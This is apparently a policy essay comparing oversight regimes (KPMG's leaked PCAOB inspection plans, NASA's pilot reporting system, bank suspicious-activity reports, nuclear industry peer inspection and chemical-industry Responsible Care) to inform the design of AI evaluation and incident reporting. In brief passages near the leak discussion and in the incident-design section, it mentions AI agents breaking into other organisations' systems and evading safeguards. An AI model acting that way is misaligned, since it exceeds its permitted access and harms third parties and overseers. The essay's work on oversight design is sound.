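KPMG used leaked inspection plans to improve its inspection results without improving most of its audits. The firm had been doing badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB. He brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine. Another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked further selections in 2016 and 2017. In 2016 KPMG staff reviewed the files for selected audits, looking for faults to fix before the inspectors arrived.

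The scheme was discovered in early 2017, after a KPMG partner reported a tip about an upcoming inspection. KPMG dismissed the people involved, and prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

A hypothetical example shows how much a leak can distort inspection results. Suppose a firm carries out 2,000 audits, of which 400 (20%) are deficient, and inspectors choose 55 at random, 11 of which are deficient. If the firm learns which 55 they will inspect and repairs 10 of the 11, the inspectors find only one deficient audit, and the published rate is about 2% instead of 20%. The true rate falls only to 19.5%, because 390 deficient audits remain.

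Predictable checks can have a similar effect without anyone breaking the law. Audit firms inspect their own work, and *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, by Aobdia and Petacchi, found that partners could predict when these inspections would happen and which of their audits the firm would choose. Teams concentrated their effort on those audits. The published version, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, reports some improvement in those clients' accounts that year. Teams returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating, but worked harder on the same client in later years after a bad one.

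A predictable check can therefore improve the work that people expect an outsider to examine, and a bad result can have a lasting effect. But the check reveals little about the rest of their work. OpenAI likewise knows roughly where Apollo will look, so a good report on the agreed models would be weaker evidence about its other models.

The leak also shows a risk in how inspection bodies recruit. The people best able to inspect an audit firm have usually worked at one and may want to work at one again. AI evaluators have similar skills to the safety staff at the companies they examine, and those companies can usually pay more.

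### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. In January 2026 the SEC announced three new board members and a new chairman, Jim Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY. Only one member of the previous board remained. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's budget for the year by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, saying that oversight should not impose excessive burdens on businesses.

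The SEC has set up its own team to pursue misconduct by auditors, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. The team intends to focus on fundamental failures and would not replace routine inspections of audits.

On 13 August the PCAOB published much better inspection results for the Big Four. Inspectors reported Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's analysis, the overall rate for 2025 would have been about 14% to 17% if the earlier improvement had simply continued.

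With about 64 audits examined at each firm, chance is very unlikely to explain the fall in the published deficiency rate. Audits may have improved a great deal, or the board may have removed findings that its inspectors had proposed. For example, if 25% of the inspected audits are deficient, inspectors find four-fifths of those, and the board publishes every finding, the published rate is 20%. That rate would fall to 8% if the share of deficient audits dropped to 10%, or if audits did not improve but the board deleted three-fifths of the findings.

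A CLS Blue Sky Blog post suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The PCAOB dated all four inspection reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, which might mean that some firms had successfully challenged their drafts. The PCAOB had also published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement, but did not do so this time. The post says that this is speculation. The law keeps drafts and challenges secret, so the PCAOB could not easily disprove the suspicion even if its inspectors had been as strict as before.

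Logothetis also wants inspectors to pay more attention to each firm's system of quality control and to review individual audits mainly to check that the system works (*Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*). This could uncover the common cause of many bad audits. It could also shift inspectors' attention from the audits themselves to descriptions of how firms manage them, a shift that Rae and Provan criticise in workplace safety.

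He answers that inspectors will still review files, and may review more of them. He told Accounting Today, in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*, that the new way of choosing files would introduce "both targeting and unpredictability". After the KPMG leak, unpredictability would be an improvement if inspectors review enough files to notice when a firm's quality system doesn't work in practice.

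The new approach relies on a quality-control standard called QC 1000. When the SEC approved the original version in 2024, it noted that the existing standards were almost 30 years old and had been written by the profession's own institute. The PCAOB, the public inspectorate, had therefore spent two decades judging firms partly by rules left over from self-regulation. The original QC 1000 required the largest firms to appoint someone from outside to exercise independent judgement about their quality control. Corso (2026) reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* that the PCAOB proposed dropping that requirement in June 2026. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved amendments to the standard on 2 November. The PCAOB had already postponed the standard by a year, to 15 December 2026.

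## Pilots and banks: two ways to run a reporting system

The PCAOB's inspectors can open an audit file themselves, but nobody can inspect every flight or bank transfer. American authorities therefore rely heavily on reports from pilots and banks. Pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from punishment, while banks face fines if they fail to report suspicious customers. Pilots' reports have led to many small fixes, though nobody can count the accidents they prevented. Banks' reports often help investigators who already have a suspect, but they start only a small share of cases.

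### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

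The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, started a reporting programme in May 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised its power to punish pilots would discourage them from trusting the programme. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots' licences, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with FAA funding, opened in April 1976.

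### From a report to a warning

A pilot who breaks an FAA rule can avoid a fine or licence suspension by reporting the violation to NASA. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it waives the penalty under conditions set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must have been inadvertent, the pilot must have reported it within 10 days of committing it or of the date when they should have noticed it, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent.

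Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and a date stamp, and deletes its own record of those details. The reporter keeps the strip as proof of having reported in time. Once an anonymous version is in the public database, NASA destroys the original, so it has no name left to give the FAA. The drawback is that nobody can check the story with the reporter later.

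When a report describes a hazard, NASA warns whoever can remove it, but cannot order them to act. A 2023 warning concerned Gipper, a radio beacon in airspace handled by controllers in Chicago. Aircraft waiting near a beacon fly an oval circuit, and the pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for this one. A crew could have turned the opposite way from what the controller expected. The FAA's chart office confirmed the discrepancy, said it was telling the Chicago control centre, and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. A system that collected only reports of accidents and pilots' violations would have missed this problem.

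NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 warnings based on these reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 warnings, or one for every 246.

The other reports can still be useful to researchers and to readers of NASA's monthly newsletter, which prints extracts. But NASA does not study them all in equal depth. When InvestigateWest looked at the system some years ago, analysts were fully processing only 20% of reports, and the budget had not grown since 1997.

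### Whether the system prevents accidents

NASA says the reports contributed to several changes in how crews work, including communication training and a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. This account comes from the reporting system's own anniversary newsletter, and other people also worked on these changes. In the same newsletter, NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

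American flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also acquired better warning equipment, aircraft and simulators. Every American airline could use the reporting system from the same date, so there is no comparison group. Britain copied the system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. A researcher could compare each country's accident records before and after it adopted the system, but fatal crashes are rare and each country was changing other things too.

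Report counts cannot settle the question either. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. In a separate scheme, monthly reports fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) could not establish how much of that drop reflected safer flying and how much reflected members reporting less.

Pilots also have the most to gain from reporting a violation when they think the FAA may have noticed it, so the database probably overrepresents such violations. This makes it a poor guide to how common a hazard is. It is much better for finding out that a hazard exists, because a single report is enough to show, for example, that two charts conflict.

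### Fines and the "crying wolf" model

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Criminals split their deposits to avoid these reports, so since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything that looks like money laundering or another crime. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Banks have reported innocent customers, including Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. A bank pays nothing for such a report but may have to pay a large fine if it misses laundering.

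Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, argues that very high fines can make these reports useless. In his model, a bank pays a small cost to check each transaction and learns whether it looks strongly or only weakly suspicious. The authority sees whether the bank filed a report, but not how strong the suspicion was. If the authority later proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. A bank that has checked a transaction will therefore report it when

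chance of laundering × chance that the authority discovers it × fine > cost of reporting.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and its checks are right 90% of the time. It will find 1,080 strongly suspicious transactions, of which 90 (about 8.3%) are laundering and 990 are legal. The other 8,920 include 10 cases of laundering (about 0.11%). Checking a transaction costs $3.60 and reporting it costs $50. The authority has a 1% chance of discovering laundering that the bank did not report.

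Filing a report costs the bank $50. With a fine of $1 million, the expected fine for not reporting a strongly suspicious transaction is 0.083 × 0.01 × $1 million, or about $833, so the bank reports it. For a weakly suspicious transaction, the expected fine is only about $11, so the bank does not report it. If the fine rises to $5 million, the expected fine for a weakly suspicious transaction rises to $56, so the bank reports everything.

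In the model, the authority investigates harder where laundering is more likely, and its chance of success rises in proportion. When the bank reports only strong suspicions, the authority has a 74% chance of proving laundering in a reported transaction. When the bank reports everything, the authority knows only that 1% of all transactions are laundering, and its chance drops to about 9%. The same happens when fines are so low that the bank doesn't check.

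| Fine | What the bank reports | Number of reports | Laundering cases reported | Laundering cases proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| $1 million | Strong suspicions | 1,080 | 90 | 67 |
| $5 million | Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 9 |

Takáts proposes lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, so that banks would think before filing. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authority would then investigate harder, which already raises a bank's chance of being caught.

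His evidence comes from American trends. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999, while estimates of the amount laundered were stable. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

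These trends fit the model but do not prove it. Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so his count excludes convictions for more serious crimes, even if a report helped secure them. He calls the evidence scattered and offers his remedies as suggestions for debate.

Better evidence from Italy points the other way. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared changes in banks' reporting after inspections with reporting by other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful information. The two findings are compatible because, in Takáts's model, stronger pressure helps until banks start to report weak suspicions.

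### How investigators use banks' reports

Institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In 2004 they filed fewer than 700,000. Banks, savings associations and credit unions file a little over half of the reports, judging by the 2025 figures in Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). The rest come from casinos, money transmitters and others. FinCEN's fines in fiscal 2025 exceeded $1.3 billion.

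Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that each report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. If that still holds, 4.8 million reports a year take 2.4 million to 14.4 million hours, the work of roughly 1,300 to 8,000 full-time staff. These figures exclude the time banks spend monitoring transactions they never report.

The most quoted official figure on how often investigators use bank reports covers cash reports. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main search system to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. Banks file these for cash transactions over $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious, so the figure doesn't show how often investigators use suspicious activity reports. It is also an imperfect measure of how often they use cash reports, because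 someone can download 5,000 reports at once without reading them, or read a summary on the search screen without the system recording it.

Some of the best figures on suspicious activity reports come from criminal investigators at the US Internal Revenue Service. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of their investigations began with a report from a financial institution, and 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report, so these reports started about 10% of all their investigations. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026) estimates that this came to about 275 investigations, or one for every 17,500 suspicious activity reports, using an average of earlier years for the total number of investigations. That ratio covers only one agency, while the FBI and hundreds of other agencies use the same reports.

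Investigators reply that a report can help long after a bank files it. Nearly 80% of the tax investigators' cases had a main subject who appeared in suspicious activity reports, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, and their chief, Guy Ficco, called the filings "essential puzzle pieces". A report about a small deposit that seems unimportant in 2026 may reveal a hidden account when the police arrest its owner in 2030. GAO found this pattern even among cash reports. Agencies had opened 5.7% of cash reports within three years of filing, but had opened 7.6% of those filed in 2014 by the end of fiscal 2023.

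This reply shows a limit of Takáts's model, in which the authority uses reports only to choose whom to investigate. An investigator who already has a name can search millions of reports in seconds, so weak reports about other people do little harm. They do much more harm when an investigator is looking for new suspects. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* quotes an investigator named Horton as saying, "If everything is important, then nothing is important," and attributes most defensive filing to banks' fear of criticism from examiners.

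Anthony, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that if reports are useful mainly after the police have a suspect, the police could get a warrant for that person's bank records instead of collecting information on everyone. A warrant would protect innocent customers better, but it would not reveal an account at a bank investigators did not know about.

### Choosing a design for AI incidents

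The two systems differ on almost every choice that the designer of a reporting duty has to make.

| Choice | Pilots | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Anything the reporter thinks worth reporting | Suspicious activity, and cash above $10,000 |
| Recipient | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | FinCEN, which can fine banks |
| Confidentiality | NASA removes the reporter's name | 464 agencies can search reports that name customers |
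| Penalty | Reporting can spare a pilot a penalty | Failing to report can bring a fine |
| Feedback | Warnings, a public database and a newsletter | General advice on threats, but little on whether a bank's own reports helped |
| Near misses | Yes, the system's main subject | Yes, a suspicion is enough |

An AI developer that reports a break-in by its own agents is more like a pilot than a bank, because the report exposes the developer's own mistake. If reporting leads to a fine or a lawsuit, the developer has a reason to keep quiet or to avoid looking for incidents. But developers, like banks, also have lawyers, who would probably advise reporting every odd thing a model did if the penalties for not reporting were heavy and the legal definition of an incident was vague.

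Aviation avoids both problems by treating near misses and accidents differently. Airlines must report accidents to federal investigators, and the waiver does not cover accidents. California could likewise keep mandatory reporting, backed by fines, for serious and easily recognised events such as unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Developers that promptly reported lesser, unintentional failures could receive some protection from penalties. Most such failures fall below SB 53's threshold.

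The protected reports would need a recipient that developers do not expect to sue them. A government testing institute such as CAISI could collect them, as NASA does in aviation, because it has technical staff and cannot fine anyone. It could also accept reports directly from engineers, as NASA does from flight attendants and mechanics, so that an engineer would not need a manager's approval to report a near miss.

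Anonymity would be harder to guarantee than in aviation, because so few companies train frontier models. The recipient could still warn other developers that, for example, a certain kind of sandbox lets agents reach the internet. It should keep the original reports, which NASA destroys, because investigators may need a developer's logs to work out what an agent did.

A lower threshold also requires more people to read the reports. NASA's analysts received about 408 reports per working day in 2023. Suspicious activity reports arrive at around 19,000 per working day, far too many to read with the same care. A developer runs so many automated tasks that a duty to report every broken rule could produce similar numbers. The threshold would therefore have to depend on what an agent gained access to or whether it evaded a safeguard.

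Banks have had little help learning which reports to leave out. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually do not record whether a report was useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones were. An AI authority would start with a few companies and could tell each one which of its reports had led to a warning or a repair elsewhere.

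## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island and chemical firms after Bhopal

American nuclear operators and chemical companies each responded to a disaster by agreeing on common safety standards. Experts from across the nuclear industry inspected the operators' plants, and an insurer and a government regulator added pressure. The operators' safety record improved greatly, though nobody can say how much the inspections contributed. The chemical companies at first checked themselves, and those that signed up to the standards cut pollution no faster than those that did not. Outside audits became compulsory in 2005, but researchers could not detect any effect on pollution or accidents.

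### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. As with TWA Flight 514, another company had already had a near miss. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but no effective warning had reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

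The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, on the advice of a presidential panel. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies, who read records and watch people work. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (the best) to 5.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting about these evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants explain the problems and their plans to the others. One executive told Claims Journal, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." He was praising his own industry's system, but the meeting makes it hard for an executive to claim ignorance of a bad report.

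The companies also have money at stake. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they jointly own, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. Under federal law, if the damage from an accident exceeds a plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay for it. Another serious accident could also turn the public against every plant.

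The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to this shared fate. The book draws on well over 100 interviews and judges the industry's self-regulation surprisingly successful. INPO's inspectors come from outside the plant but within the industry. In 2007, INPO's board consisted of 14 chief executives and presidents of member companies, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC, a federal agency, can order a plant to shut down, but INPO cannot.

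### The Peach Bottom shutdown

According to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, in December 1984, called the problems "longstanding", and found a year later that performance was still declining. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, later told the NRC (1988) that it had reorganised its nuclear management late in 1986, but the reorganisation did not solve the problem.

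On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Managers had knowingly tolerated this, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. That September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, blamed sloppy management and told the company's executives that they could not restart the plant any time soon (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987)).

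INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the Peach Bottom plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*. In January 1988 INPO sent the plant's operator a report highly critical of its top management. The company's chairman and president left within months, and the first reactor restarted in 1989.

INPO had recognised the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings and the embarrassment of a bad evaluation did not reverse it. Its criticism had more influence once the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day. Rees also considered the regulator important, calling the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

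Not all of the improvement at Peach Bottom lasted. In 2008 the NRC issued a finding against the plant because security guards had been sleeping on duty, again with managers' knowledge. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC had treated this case far more leniently than the first.

### Fewer emergency shutdowns

A reactor shuts down automatically when an instrument reading passes a safety limit. These emergency shutdowns usually mean that equipment has failed or somebody has made a mistake, so the industry counts them to measure how well it runs its plants. A typical American reactor had about seven a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010.

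INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, including better control rooms and training. Operators gained experience too, and they wanted to avoid shutdowns because an idle reactor earns nothing. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers have no American plants outside it for comparison. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives this as a reason such schemes are difficult to evaluate in industries with few companies.

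The number of automatic shutdowns can also fall without any gain in safety. An operator who sees a reading approach the limit could shut the reactor down by hand, and the count would not include it. More seriously, the count misses dangers that develop slowly and do not affect the instruments.

The absence of another U.S. meltdown is weaker evidence of improved safety than it may seem. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a critic as saying that the NRC had put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50%. If that estimate had been right and safety had never improved, the country would still have had about a 25% chance of going 40 years without one (0.5 × 0.5).

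### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held in the high-pressure water, and it was never designed to do that. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly and depended on its emergency cooling system for safety.

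The lid had been corroding for years. Staff had seen boric acid on it and repeatedly replaced filters clogged with rust, but the company had not cleaned the lid thoroughly enough to inspect the metal. INPO evaluated the plant during those years but did not prevent the damage.

The NRC also missed the damage at Davis-Besse. In 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, persuaded the NRC to let the plant keep running until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced that decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

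Either inspectorate could have insisted on seeing the bare metal at Davis-Besse, but both relied partly on what the operator told them. The case shows that two layers of monitoring can fail together in this way. It involves only one plant, so it does not show that INPO's inspections were generally poor.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

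The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering matters from pollution to emergency planning. The codes set out what companies had to organise, without requiring specific results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

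Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains this leniency, because it limits how far rival companies can punish one another.

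In 1992 campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group tested the members' promise to be open about their policies by telephoning 192 participating plants with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies. These shared a name with INPO's inspections, but the reviewers checked whether a company had suitable procedures and did not report violations of the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only 25% of plants were willing and able to give them the information the programme required.

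### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal Toxic Release Inventory. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and branch of the industry. Otherwise, a large pesticide factory would look worse than a small bottler of industrial gases however well its managers ran it.

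The companies that joined the programme tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than others in the same branch of the industry. Heavy polluters may have had the most to learn from it, or the most need of good publicity. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year, and was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that relied on companies joining or leaving.

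Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After Responsible Care began, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led campaigners to focus on non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse than they were.

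Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for Dow because it must do some of the work anyway. Membership then also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana. If companies that join for such reasons also cut pollution at their other plants, the programme probably caused the cuts. This method, called instrumental variables, assumes that Dow does not just copy the New Jersey improvements in Louisiana.

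An early version of the study found no reduction in pollution per worker, and in some calculations membership raised toxic air pollution per worker by 7% to 9%. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership raised total toxic pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel three to four years of progress. The estimates vary too much to support a precise figure for the harm, but neither research team found any sign that the programme had reduced pollution.

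### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied accidents at American chemical plants that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and found 304 such accidents in 23,780 annual observations of plants between 1988 and 2001.

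Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants (1.59 per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12), but members may have run more dangerous plants. To correct for this, the researchers used the share of a company's pollution that was subject to strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that already had to cut these pollutants would pay little extra to join, and the researchers argue that the equipment for cutting them has little to do with preventing falls or explosions.

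The table gives their estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year. The second column covers only those accidents in the first that involved leaks, fires, explosions or high pressure, or breaches of safety rules related to the programme's codes.

| | All accidents | Accidents related to processes or codes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate without the programme | 4.31 | 6.70 |
| Estimated rate with the programme | 1.32 | 0.95 |
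| Estimated reduction | 2.99 | 5.75 |

The programme may well have prevented some accidents even without outside checks, but probably far fewer than the estimated cut of 69% suggests. The estimates in the first row cannot both be right, because a subset of accidents cannot be more common than all accidents. The first column also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. The estimated reductions are significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme instead gave a smaller estimated reduction, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

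The contrast with pollution is still plausible. An accident can stop production, injure staff and raise insurance costs, so a company benefits from preventing it. Managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and no law limited emissions of some of the chemicals in the federal inventory. Responsible Care made chief executives sign a report and discuss their records with one another, which could be enough to make them prevent accidents, since doing so was already in their interest.

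An AI developer likewise has good commercial reasons to stop its agents from breaking into other companies, because the 2026 incidents led to lawsuits and halted training. It has less reason to spend money on a risk that would mostly harm other people. Voluntary schemes are therefore likely to be weakest against the risks from which the public most needs protection.

Any effect on accidents may also have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that early members gained the most or that the rest of the industry caught up. By 2002 the association recognised that federal regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements.

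### When outside audits became compulsory

Critics had blamed the programme's poor results on the lack of independent checks. In June 2002 the association decided to require certification by outside auditors, starting in 2005. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Companies outside the association faced no such requirement, which gave researchers an unusually direct way to test the effect of adding external monitoring to self-regulation.

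The study compared the change in members' emissions with the change in other chemical companies' emissions over the same period. Suppose members' average emissions fell from 100 tonnes to 70 after certification began, while other companies' fell from 60 to 40. Members cut 30 tonnes but would probably have cut 20 of those without certification, so its estimated effect is 10 tonnes. This assumes that without certification both groups' emissions would have changed by the same amount.

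*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used this method on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Both results held when the researchers accounted for companies choosing whether to join.

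The study may have been too small to detect a reduction in accidents. It had 10,315 annual observations of plants. If a third of these covered members' plants, as in the earlier accident study, and were spread evenly over the 15 years, about 1,400 would come from members after 2005. At the members' earlier accident rate, those plants would have had about 22 accidents. Chance alone could easily change that number by five, so certification might have prevented several accidents without the researchers detecting an effect. Their 2014 draft used about twice as many observations and also found no significant effect.

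As with revalidation, both studies could also have missed improvements that companies made between the announcement in 2002 and the first audits in 2005.

The results were most likely disappointing because the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting goals, monitoring progress and correcting problems. The programme still did not define an acceptable level of pollution, so a company could pass with an orderly system and modest goals. An auditor who checks an AI developer against its own safety framework would have the same problem if the framework required little. By contrast, the PCAOB's inspectors, who did improve audits of internal controls, examined the audit work itself and could tell a firm that it had gathered too little evidence.

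Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first studied Responsible Care, wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that their work had helped the programme "achieve its promise". The later studies give that claim little support. King also argues that successful schemes need both impartial checks and outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation. This argument fits the evidence better, since certification added impartial checks but little outside pressure.

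The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member plants undergo outside audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It does not compare members with other companies, whose emissions may have fallen just as much, so the figures do not show whether membership reduced emissions.

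### Secret inspections and public trust

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak openly and its inspectors can be blunt. If frank reports could end up in lawsuits or newspapers, plant managers would be more careful about what they let inspectors see. In 1992 a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument when it ruled that the NRC could refuse a campaign group's request for safety reports that INPO had given the agency voluntarily.

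The arrangement partly resembles O'Neill's "intelligent accountability", because people with relevant experience judge the plants. But the public can't tell a thorough inspection from a lenient one. People living near Peach Bottom in 1985 had no right to see INPO's findings of longstanding problems there. They could not have known whether to trust the plant, and a general assurance that experts inspected it would have misled them.

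Other reporting systems keep different information secret. NASA publishes pilots' reports after removing the names, and some evaluators inside AI companies have won the right to publish their findings. Nuclear power relies on two inspectorates. INPO works in private, while the NRC keeps its own inspectors at every plant and publishes most of their reports. The public can therefore rely on the NRC without seeing INPO's ratings, if the NRC is competent and independent.

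The Project On Government Oversight quotes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down that same year, so it could evidently still be firm, but its delay over Davis-Besse supports the complaint.

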